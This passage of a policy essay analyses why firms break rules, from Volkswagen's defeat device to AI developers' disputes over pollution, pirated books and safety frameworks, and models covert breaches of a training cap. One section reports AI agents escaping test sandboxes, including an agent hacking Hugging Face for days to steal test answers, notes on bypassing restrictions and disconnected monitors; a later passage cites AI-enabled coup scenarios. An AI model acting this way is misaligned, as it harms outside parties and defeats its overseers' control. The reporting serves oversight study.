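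It also leaves open what the top executives knew. The managers it describes all ranked below the Management Board. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, part of its 2017 annual report, likewise places the decision below Board level, but the company had an obvious interest in that account. Prosecutors in both countries charged Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until September 2015, who denied wrongdoing. *Ex-Audi CEO Stadler Admits Role In Emissions Scandal For Plea Agreement* (Webb, 2023) reports that Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, admitted a role in the scandal in 2023 but said he had not known the cars had been manipulated. His statement is poor evidence either way because it was part of a plea deal.

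German courts are still deciding who knew about the device. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, but the verdict is under appeal. On 24 November 2026 the same court opened the last of its large diesel trials, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the device and failing to stop production and sales, which affected more than nine million vehicles. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. The trials may well change the account of who knew, but are less likely to change what is known about what the engineers built.

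A single case cannot show how often any of these pressures leads to cheating, but it can count against an explanation if the evidence contradicts what the explanation predicts:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Unreachable target | Staff who could not meet the goal lawfully, could not change it and feared missing it |
| Competitors | Worry about losing customers, or a belief that other carmakers cheated |
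| Normalization of deviance | Small steps, and people who no longer noticed a breach |
| Neutralization | Reasons, recorded before the decision, why the cheating was acceptable |
| Calculation | Estimates of the gain, the penalty and the risk before the decision |

### A target that was costly to reach

Volkswagen could meet the nitrogen oxide limit, since its cars did so in every official test. The difficulty was building a car that met the limit all the time and still sold well. Records show that meeting the limit all the time would have made cars with Audi's larger engine use more of the fluid that neutralizes nitrogen oxides, which would have meant a larger tank, a smaller trunk and more frequent servicing. The smaller engine would presumably have needed a sturdier exhaust system, judging by the parts that failed in 2012.

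Compliance was therefore expensive but possible for the company, though it may well have been impossible for an engineer ordered to build a car that both passed emissions tests and sold. That would have put the engineers under strain, and when they tried to have the plan changed, the head of the department refused.

The heads of the department had more choice. They could have told the Management Board that the American plan needed more time or money, or that the company should abandon it. No such attempt appears in the statement of facts. The company's survival didn't depend on the plan either. Volkswagen cheated on about 11 million vehicles worldwide, and only about 5 percent of them were American. Giving up American diesel sales would have set back a project that mattered to the company, and perhaps the careers of the people running it. Strain is a plausible explanation of why engineers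 went along, but a weaker one of why their superiors chose the software.

The objections also show that people with the same goal and deadline disagreed about what to do. Something else must have influenced the decision, even if it was only who had the authority to make it.

### Customers, rivals and tighter limits

Fear of losing customers played a part. Managers worried about demand when they chose the software for the smaller engine, and Audi's engineers kept the fluid tank small so the cars would be easier to sell. Buyers notice a small trunk but can't measure nitrogen oxides, so an honest carmaker would have got little credit for clean exhaust.

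There is no comparable evidence that Volkswagen cheated because it thought its rivals did. The statement of facts does not discuss other carmakers' compliance. Volkswagen knew about some rivals' shortcomings through its agreement with BMW and Daimler to keep fluid tanks small, but that agreement does not show what the engine developers believed about the American market in 2006.

The operations researchers Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra studied the same pressures across the European industry, in work described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017). They already had roadside sensor data on the nitrogen oxide emissions of 288,350 passing vehicles between 2000 and 2012. Because the sensors measured cars on the road, a defeat device designed to detect laboratory tests could not hide these emissions. Hu and Chopra built models that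 related the emissions to the strictness of the limit, the car's price and features, and competition. They measured competition by the carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

Misconduct was more common where competition was stronger. The probability of misconduct also rose by 1.72 percent for every 1 percent that the European Union tightened its limit, which according to Chopra was almost twice the effect of both kinds of competition together. Carmakers complied more on expensive cars, whose profit margins could cover the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about acceleration.

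Hu and Chopra explain this with the economists' basic rule: a tighter limit makes compliance more expensive, so a firm gains more by cheating if the expected penalty stays the same. Volkswagen's history fits this explanation, since the company developed the software just as the American limit became stricter.

The sensor readings don't show whether a maker intended to cheat, however, because a car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without containing software that recognizes a test. Part of the effect may also be automatic. If a regulator lowers a limit from 100 to 80, a car that emits 90 becomes non-compliant although its maker has done nothing new. The model is therefore better evidence about how often cars exceeded the limit than about how often firms deliberately cheated.

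After the scandal, the European Union doubled the amount of nitrogen oxides it allowed. Hu and Chopra used their model to predict that the looser limit would reduce misconduct by 9 to 11 percent in the short term, because more carmakers would find it worthwhile to comply. The 1.72 figure would suggest a far larger reduction, so it presumably holds only for small changes in the limit.

Some critics saw the looser limit as regulators giving in to the industry they were supposed to oversee. This is a strong objection, because a carmaker that had spent money to meet the old limit lost its advantage over competitors that had not, and the whole industry learned that regulators may loosen a rule if enough firms break it. Chopra and Hu reply that the change should be temporary, and that regulators can tighten the limit again once they can detect cheating.

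A fall in misconduct also doesn't guarantee cleaner air. Suppose that 50 of 100 cars emit exactly the limit of 80 units each and the other 50 cheat and emit 400 each, for a total of 24,000. The regulator then doubles the limit to 160, and the number of cheating cars falls to 45. If the 55 compliant cars now emit 160 each, total pollution rises by 12 percent, to 26,800. Better detection would avoid this problem, and Chopra sees no point in tightening standards without it.

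Chopra does not think that every firm in Volkswagen's position would have done the same. He argues that Volkswagen recognized a weakness in the monitoring and set out to exploit it, rather than trying to meet the limit and failing.

### Whether Audi's software made the step feel small

Normalization of deviance is a poor explanation for the 2006 decision. If it were right, the engineers should have treated Audi's software as an ordinary tool and adapted it without much thought. But an engineer recognized in an email to colleagues on 17 May that the software existed to beat the test, before the company had sold any cars with it in the United States. Others objected in the autumn, and the head of the department probably would not have told staff not to get caught if they had all thought the software was acceptable.

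Audi's example may still have helped Volkswagen's engineers in a more practical way, by giving them the idea and showing that it could be done. The harmless name could also have made the software easier to discuss. Both effects were possible even if everyone involved still recognised the breach.

Normalization fits the later years better. The employees who objected in 2012 and 2013 objected specifically to the steering wheel detection, which expanded a device that had been in use for years. They seem to have compared the new version with the existing one, much as NASA's engineers compared each damaged seal with the last. The cheating also continued under four successive heads of engine development between 2005 and 2015, all of whom took part, so it can't have depended on one unusually dishonest manager.

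Habit does not fully explain even this period. The manager who ordered engineers to destroy a document in July 2012 had joined Volkswagen only nine months earlier, a short time to get used to a breach. Someone who thought the practice was normal would also have had no reason to destroy evidence of it.

### Few signs of a justification

The statement of facts does not record anyone in 2006 giving a reason for thinking the software was acceptable. An engineer might have reasoned that diesels burn less fuel and so help the environment in another way, but nothing in the document supports this.

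Volkswagen has since argued that the software was unlawful only in the United States. Even if this is right, it is no defence for the American cars. American law did allow some software that weakened emission controls, for instance to protect the engine from damage, and engineers might sincerely disagree about how far that exception went. But the exception could not cover software whose purpose was to recognize a test. Volkswagen also left the software out of its applications for certificates, because it would not have received the certificates if it had disclosed it.

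So the violation was deliberate, and the managers apparently went ahead without needing to believe that it was right. This is only weak evidence against the view that people must first justify a breach to themselves, because the prosecutors had little reason to look for private justifications.

### What Volkswagen stood to gain and lose

The instruction not to get caught shows that the head of the department was thinking about detection in 2006, but it doesn't show that anyone had estimated the penalty. The first estimate in the statement of facts dates from 28 April 2014, when Volkswagen had already been selling the cars for years. That day, employees told the manager responsible for product safety how much the company might have to pay per vehicle.

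Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That is about $7,300 per car. Autoblog's *Volkswagen pleads guilty in emissions scandal, could pay $25B* (2017) put the possible total at $25 billion, or about $42,000 per car, which is more than a new Jetta cost.

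Nobody has published what Volkswagen gained from the American cars, but a rough estimate is enough here. If it earned an extra $3,000 on each car, the total gain was about $1.8 billion. With a loss of $25 billion if caught, cheating would have been worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below about 7 percent. Interest would change that threshold somewhat, though the profits, like the losses, came years after the decision.

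In 2006 the managers could not have known that the loss would be so large. The closest precedent was the 1998 settlement with the truck engine makers, which cost them about $760 per engine in penalties and other spending. At that rate, 590,000 cars would have cost Volkswagen about $450 million, and the company would have made money even if it had been certain to be caught. There is no evidence that the managers looked at this precedent. Still, the precedent shows that it is risky to infer what a firm expected from what it eventually paid, so the final bill does not prove that the managers were irrational. The bill doesn't point to a deterrence trap either, since Volkswagen was large enough to pay it.

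The basic rule may describe 2014 and 2015 better than 2006. Once regulators were asking questions, the managers could no longer obey the law to avoid the penalty for cars already sold. They could confess and certainly pay, or lie and perhaps pay nothing. If, for example, a confession in 2014 would have cost $10 billion and discovery after further lies $25 billion, lying would have been cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery was below 40 percent. Lying also kept the business going, since the script of August 2015 was meant to win approval for the next year's cars. Employees who deleted documents did so to protect themselves as well as the company, and American prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees by January 2017.

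A larger fine can therefore discourage firms from starting to cheat, but it can also discourage those already cheating from admitting it. A regulator can weaken the second effect by fining firms much less if they confess early. If confessing in 2014 had cost Volkswagen $2 billion, lying would have been cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below 8 percent. The response to the EPA's 1991 amnesty on chemical risks suggests that such discounts can work. But a firm that can count on a discount also risks less by cheating in the first place.

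## How AI developers have behaved under existing rules

No AI developer is known to have deceived a regulator for years as Volkswagen did, and none can have broken a training cap, because no cap is in force. But some other laws do slow developers down, and disputes over air pollution, copyright and safety reporting give some idea of how they respond. Courts have settled few of these disputes, so much of the evidence consists of allegations.

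### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. In 2025 it wanted electricity quickly for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and a subsidiary bought land about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, for gas turbines. The Clean Air Act generally requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of pollution, and the permit obliges the company to use the best available controls.

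On 25 July 2025 an xAI vice president told Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines needed no permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer and "temporary" because each would remain for less than twelve months. The first three arrived on 1 August.

The NAACP, an American civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026. *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI and its subsidiary installed 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It also alleges that xAI had earlier run turbines without permits at its first Memphis data centre. The NAACP asks the court to stop xAI from running the turbines until it has permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day.

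The figure of 27 is well supported, because xAI's own consultant reported it to the regulator and satellite photographs match it. The fleet then grew to 46 by early May, according to the regulator's count reported in Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*, and to 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

Some lawyers thought xAI was in the right. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) argued that the turbines were modular units for short-term use until the site had a grid connection. But under an existing federal emission standard, a turbine could count as stationary even when mounted on a vehicle. The EPA repeated this in a new rule on 15 January 2026, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* by the law firm Greenberg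 Traurig. The firm adds that the two sides may dispute whether a rule about emission standards also governs permits. Nearly two weeks after the new rule, a thermal camera on a drone filmed turbines running at the site, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in the case.

The federal government took xAI's side. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed in June, that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce federal law, so a private group cannot continue a lawsuit that the government wants to end. The department attached a statement by a Pentagon official who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and said it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Mississippi's governor also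 opposed the suit. The head of the EPA later backed the motion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Joins DOJ's Legal Defense of Musk's xAI*, although the agency's own January rule had weakened xAI's case.

The court rejected both attempts to end the lawsuit. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it on its own authority (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

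On 30 October Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the turbines are not mobile sources under the state's rules. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the judge has not decided whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act. The denial is the latest event on Earthjustice's case page, so the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines appears undecided.

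### Contested reading or open breach

xAI started with a contested reading of the law, which falls between honest error and concealment. It told the regulator what it planned, and the regulator agreed in writing that this was lawful. xAI also had a consultant email the authorities whenever more turbines arrived, which a company trying to hide them would not have done.

It is less clear what people at xAI believed by the spring of 2026. By then they had the EPA's January rule and a formal notice from the NAACP, dated 13 February, that set out the alleged violations. If they strongly suspected that the exemption gave them no legal protection, adding about 30 more turbines was a deliberate violation, though an open one. No internal messages that would settle this have become public. Since the October ruling, xAI can rely on the "mobile" exemption only if it expects a higher court to restore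 it.

xAI did have a lawful alternative. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says that the subsidiary applied on 22 August 2025 for a permit for a different, cleaner set of turbines and received it on 11 March 2026. These would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter of what the 27 turbines could emit. By starting with the trailer-mounted turbines, xAI avoided a wait of nearly seven months for the permit, plus the time needed to build the permitted plant.

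The possible penalty is small for a project of this size. If the court counted one violation a day from 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026, the maximum would be about $57 million, and it could be several times higher if the court counted several violations a day. But a large AI data centre costs billions of dollars, and leaving one without power for seven months could easily cost its owner more than the penalty. The decision is therefore consistent with the economists' basic rule, though there is no evidence that anyone at xAI made this calculation.

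The government's support makes a penalty even less likely. xAI has the military to defend it against regulators, while Uber relied on its customers. A government that depends on a developer's models may be just as reluctant to enforce a training cap against that developer. Mary Rock, one of the NAACP's lawyers, suspects that other AI companies are watching to see what xAI can get away with. She has an interest in saying so, but paper mills responded to how regulators treated neighbouring mills, and AI companies might do the same.

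### Books from pirate libraries

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text and value books because they are long and carefully edited. Library Genesis, or LibGen, is an online library that offers millions of books without the copyright owners' permission. Meta and Anthropic both downloaded books from it. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and both companies argued that copying books to train a model qualifies.

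Richard Kadrey and other writers sued Meta in 2023, and the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, made internal messages public. In one, an engineer wrote that downloading the books through a file-sharing network on a company laptop did not feel right. According to another, the AI team had approval to use LibGen for its next model after the question was escalated to "MZ", the initials of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. According to the same message, LibGen was essential for matching the best models, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were rumored to be using it too, and Meta would in no case publicly disclose having trained on it.

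These messages are better evidence of motive than most of what researchers have on corporate crime, because employees wrote them while the company was making the decision. Unlike the records of Volkswagen's case, they show a belief that rivals were already doing the same thing. Meta had only a rumour about its rivals, but in the payoff table for two firms, a rumour can be enough to lead a firm to do the same. The messages also show that the decision reached the top of the company, or at least that the staff involved thought so.

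Meta nevertheless won the main part of the case. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that its training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, mainly because they had not produced good evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their work. He stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. He also left open a claim that Meta had illegally shared books with other users of the file-sharing network while downloading them.

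In the same week, Judge William Alsup came to a different conclusion about downloading in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He held that training on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. He found that Anthropic knew the copies from LibGen and a second library were pirated. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

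In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the downloaded files. It did not admit wrongdoing, and because it settled, no jury decided whether it had infringed copyright wilfully.

Anthropic and Meta came closer to a concealed breach than xAI did. Their staff knew the copies were pirated, and Meta planned to keep its use of them quiet. But a person can know that a copy was made illegally without knowing whether the law forbids training on it, and two federal judges disagreed in the same week about how to treat the downloads. Anthropic probably did break the law deliberately, given Alsup's findings about what it knew and why it did not buy the books. Meta's conduct is harder to classify, because Chhabria found no violation in the training. A company can hide its conduct for fear that it is illegal, and the conduct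 can still turn out to be mostly legal.

The settlement also shows how growth can protect a start-up from a large penalty, which it can't pay if it fails but can easily afford if it succeeds. When Anthropic downloaded the LibGen books in 2021, it had raised $124 million. A $1.5 billion bill would have bankrupted it, so its owners could have lost only a small part of that sum. By the time it settled, investors valued it at $183 billion, and the payment was less than 1 percent of that.

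Anthropic could have owed more than it agreed to pay. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or up to $72 billion for the books in the settlement. That is probably why the company settled after winning on the question of training. But no public evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic had estimated such sums in 2021.

### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

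California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Each developer decides what goes into its framework and can change it.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to keep such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

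OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently over long periods. In its tests, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

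This too looks like a contested reading. OpenAI disclosed it in the safety report released with the model, before anyone had accused the company, which makes it more likely that OpenAI believed what it said. But OpenAI also wrote the rule, so it could have fixed any ambiguous wording before the release. It published its clarification only at the release.

The second dispute concerns a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the Californian requirement. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project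 now alleges at least three violations in 2026.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity, "critical". The Midas Project objects that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

Anyone reading the reports can see that the tiers are missing, but can't tell whether OpenAI assessed the models and left out the results or never assessed them in this way. The second would be more serious, because a company that has not assessed a risk does not know which of its own precautions apply.

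OpenAI would have gained very little from a deliberate violation, because it could have published the tiers or changed the framework to say that it would use the older assessments instead. Neglect, or poor coordination between the people responsible for the two documents, seems more likely than a plan. The omission was also easy to spot, and someone trying to deceive the state would presumably have filled in a reassuring number.

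California does not appear to have ruled on any of these allegations. In February the attorney general's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so its silence does not mean it has accepted OpenAI's explanation. Until a regulator or court decides, developers will not know how strictly California will interpret their frameworks, and those that prefer a loose interpretation have little reason to abandon it.

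### Break-outs and training pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had taken serious unauthorized actions, and each stopped some training in response. This is the best recent evidence that developers will report bad news about themselves and accept a delay.

The OpenAI incident happened during a test of how well its models could hack. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agent used a software flaw to reach the internet, then spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

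In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues in other states said, relying on press reports, that the company did not know its agent had escaped until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. They also listed earlier warnings, including notes an agent had left on how to get around OpenAI's internal restrictions and tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. They said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, asked it to preserve its records and demanded that it stop such tests until it could run them safely.

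No court has tested these accusations. Even if they are all true, the break-in was not a deliberate violation by OpenAI, because nobody at the company wanted the agent to attack Hugging Face. It was somewhere between honest error and neglect, depending on how seriously staff should have taken the earlier warnings.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic then said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of the two incidents that led to this decision, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The model continued to assume it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

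Both companies also brought in METR, an organization that tests AI models, to review what had happened. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity automatically if they cannot resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

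The pauses are evidence against the view that developers always put competition first. No law required them, and each company gave up training time while its rivals could continue. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had also signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

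But outsiders already knew about the incidents that prompted the pauses. Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, and a government institute was running the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved. Neither company could have counted on keeping the incidents secret, so we can't infer much from their openness about what they would do if nobody outside knew. Both were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible. And they paused only some training, with no public way for outsiders to check how much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but asked for slowdowns that are predictable and verifiable.

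### Pressure without covert training

Almost all of these disputes involved steps that would have taken the company time. xAI would have had to wait for a permit, and Meta and Anthropic would have had to negotiate licences or buy books. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI for programming, and extra safeguards would presumably have delayed it. The exception is the missing risk tiers, which would have taken little time to publish.

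The pressure seems to come mainly from rivals, but only Meta's messages show this directly. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI boasts on its website about how fast it built its data centres, but a company might do that because it is racing rivals or simply because it likes to build quickly. None of the companies was obviously under strain in the strict sense, since each could have obeyed the rule and released a product later, and none is known to have faced collapse if it did.

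Developers facing this pressure mostly chose a reading of the rule that let them continue. A training cap would probably lead to similar arguments, for example about which operations count towards the total. Outsiders can see open disputes but not concealed violations, so these cases don't establish that developers prefer open disputes to concealment.

None of these events was covert training. The Clean Air Act limits pollution and SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety plans, but neither forbids a training run. xAI reported its turbines to the state, and OpenAI's missing tiers were visible in its own publications. The agents that escaped did so in tests, against their developers' wishes.

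The pirated books come closest, because copyright law can forbid a developer to train on certain material, and Meta meant to keep its use of LibGen secret. But copyright law does not limit the size of a training run, and no regulator inspects training data for pirated books. Meta and Anthropic only had to say nothing and hope that the books' authors would not find out, whereas a developer facing inspections might have to lie to an inspector.

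In each case, someone other than a government inspector exposed the conduct. Local residents complained about the turbines and photographers recorded them from the air, a watchdog compared OpenAI's reports with its promises, and Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its systems. A forbidden training run might leave no such evidence. The book downloads also left few outward signs, and the most revealing evidence emerged years later, when authors sued and the companies had to hand over internal records.

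## When an AI developer would choose covert training: the argument premise by premise

Suppose a law forbids every developer in a country to train a model above a set limit, and inspectors check that developers comply. The argument that a developer would break this cap in secret has five premises:

1. *Gain.* The developer expects to gain more from the forbidden run than it expects to lose through punishment.
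2. *Commitments.* It has made promises to investors, lenders or customers that it can't keep under the cap.
3. *Rivals.* It believes that its rivals are breaking the cap.
4. *Justification.* The people who decide have a reason that makes the breach feel right.
5. *Secrecy.* They expect the run to stay secret.

If the five premises were independent and each 50 percent likely, the chance that all were true would be only about 3 percent. But they tend to occur together. A developer that has promised too much or fears a cheating rival also has more to gain from the run, and one that believes it can keep the run secret expects a smaller penalty. A developer also doesn't need all five to choose covert training. Volkswagen cheated without any recorded justification, and there is no sign that it thought rivals were cheating in America. Gain and secrecy seem the most necessary, because a developer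 that expected inspectors to discover the run would have little reason to hide it.

### The gain and the penalty

Take a developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year. It expects a forbidden run to earn it an extra $30 billion on average, because the model would be better than any lawful one. These amounts, and the last two losses in the table, are invented:

| Punishment | Loss to the developer | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
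|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine, for ten violations | $10 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| The EU's maximum fine | $1.5 billion | Even certainty is not enough |
| No use of its chips for a year | $100 billion | 30 percent |
| Loss of its licence to develop AI | $400 billion | 7.5 percent |

The two fines are based on existing laws. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to Forlini. Under the EU's AI Act the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. Neither law forbids a training run, so these penalties are for breaking other duties. A law that capped training could set higher ones, but if lawmakers copied the existing amounts, a developer could treat the fine as a small cost of the project. With a 25 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $120 billion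 to cancel the gain, which is more than two years' turnover. Many developers could not pay that much, so the deterrence trap applies here too.

Losing chips or a licence would therefore deter much better than a fine. Prison would deter the people who make the decision, however rich their company is. If a chief executive would personally gain $200 million from the run but would pay $2 billion to stay out of prison, a 10 percent chance of prison would be enough to deter them.

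Even if the regulator always had the model deleted before it earned anything and also imposed the European fine, cheating would still pay unless the chance of getting caught was above about 95 percent. Ignoring the cost of the run, a developer that got caught would be only $1.5 billion worse off than if it had obeyed.

The best objection to this premise is that the gain may be much smaller than $30 billion. A developer earns most of its money from customers, and customers and rivals would notice a model that was much better than one trained within the legal cap should be. If the developer could use the model only internally and gained $5 billion from it, a 1.25 percent chance of losing its licence would be enough to deter it. This objection is weaker for a model only slightly above the cap, because better algorithms could explain the improvement.

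Lawmakers could make the premise false by letting the regulator withdraw chips and licences, and by giving it enough inspectors to make withdrawal a real risk. A regulator may hesitate to close a large company, so it would also need milder penalties it is willing to use, such as suspending access to some of the chips.

### Too useful or too powerful to punish

The calculation so far assumes that the chance of punishment is the same whether or not the training run succeeds. This is reasonable for most corporate crimes, since polluting does not make a chemical company harder to prosecute, but a successful training run might make an AI developer harder to prosecute.

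Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its licence. The expected loss is $40 billion, more than the $30 billion gain, so it obeys. Now suppose the run has a 50 percent chance of producing a model the government badly wants, and that such a model would cut the chance of punishment to 2 percent. The average chance falls to 6 percent and the expected loss to $24 billion, so the developer cheats. A harsher penalty in the statute would not reliably help, because a government that needs the model may not impose it.

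The Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines partly because the military uses Grok, which is some evidence that governments already protect useful developers. In a more extreme case, a developer could become too powerful for anyone to punish. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group that controlled advanced AI could replace striking workers, and even its own human supporters, with AI systems, so that it no longer depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.

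The extreme version requires a model far beyond today's, and no developer could be confident of getting one from a single run. A government that took the possibility seriously would also have a strong reason to act at the first suspicion. The milder version is more worrying in practice because it requires only that officials value the model more than enforcing the law.

Timing matters a lot in either case, because if inspectors stop a run before it finishes, the developer has nothing to offer the government in return for leniency. Lawmakers could also let courts and other parties enforce the cap, so that officials who want to use the model are not the only ones who can punish the developer.

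### Promises that depend on a larger model

A developer may have borrowed money to build data centres, or sold shares to investors who expect much more capable models every year. If a cap then makes those models illegal, and the developer can neither renegotiate its promises nor afford to break them, it is under strain.

A training cap probably creates fewer such promises than it seems to, because chips have other uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. If a cap limits capability research, the developer can use the freed compute to serve customers. A developer that owes its lenders $10 billion a year and can earn $12 billion from lawful models will survive the cap, even if it had hoped to earn $30 billion.

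A new law also gives managers an unusually good excuse for missing a target. An AI developer's chief executive could tell investors that every other developer had missed the same target because of the same law. Wells Fargo's branch managers could not give their superiors a similar excuse for missing sales goals. The developer's investors might still lose a great deal of money, but they would have little reason to blame its managers.

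The premise is more plausible for people inside the company. If the board leaves a research division's old capability target in place after the cap takes effect, the head of the division may have to choose between missing it and breaking the law. A developer that needs a larger model to repay its debts is also under pressure. Legislators could reduce both pressures by announcing a cap well before it takes effect, so that companies can stop making promises that depend on forbidden models. Boards could rewrite internal targets on the day the law passes.

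### Rivals and the first race model

In the payoff table for two chemical firms, a firm willing to obey could cheat because it thought its competitor was cheating. AI researchers and economists have studied similar choices in models of a race to build powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later studies often cite.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

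A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected benefit is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. This costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost:

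*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity between them falls to 0.5, they take no risk. With μ and *e* both at 1, five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team considers only its lead over the second team and sets its safety level to that lead divided by *e*. With two teams, and μ and *e* again at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The extra danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to take large risks to stay ahead.

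Exceeding a training cap is another way to trade safety for speed, so the model suggests that a developer is more tempted to do it when it dislikes its rivals and when they are close behind. But the model includes no law, regulator or penalty. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down after seeing a rival slow down.

### What later models change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms care only about profit and see each other's progress, so a firm that races can expect its rival to respond.

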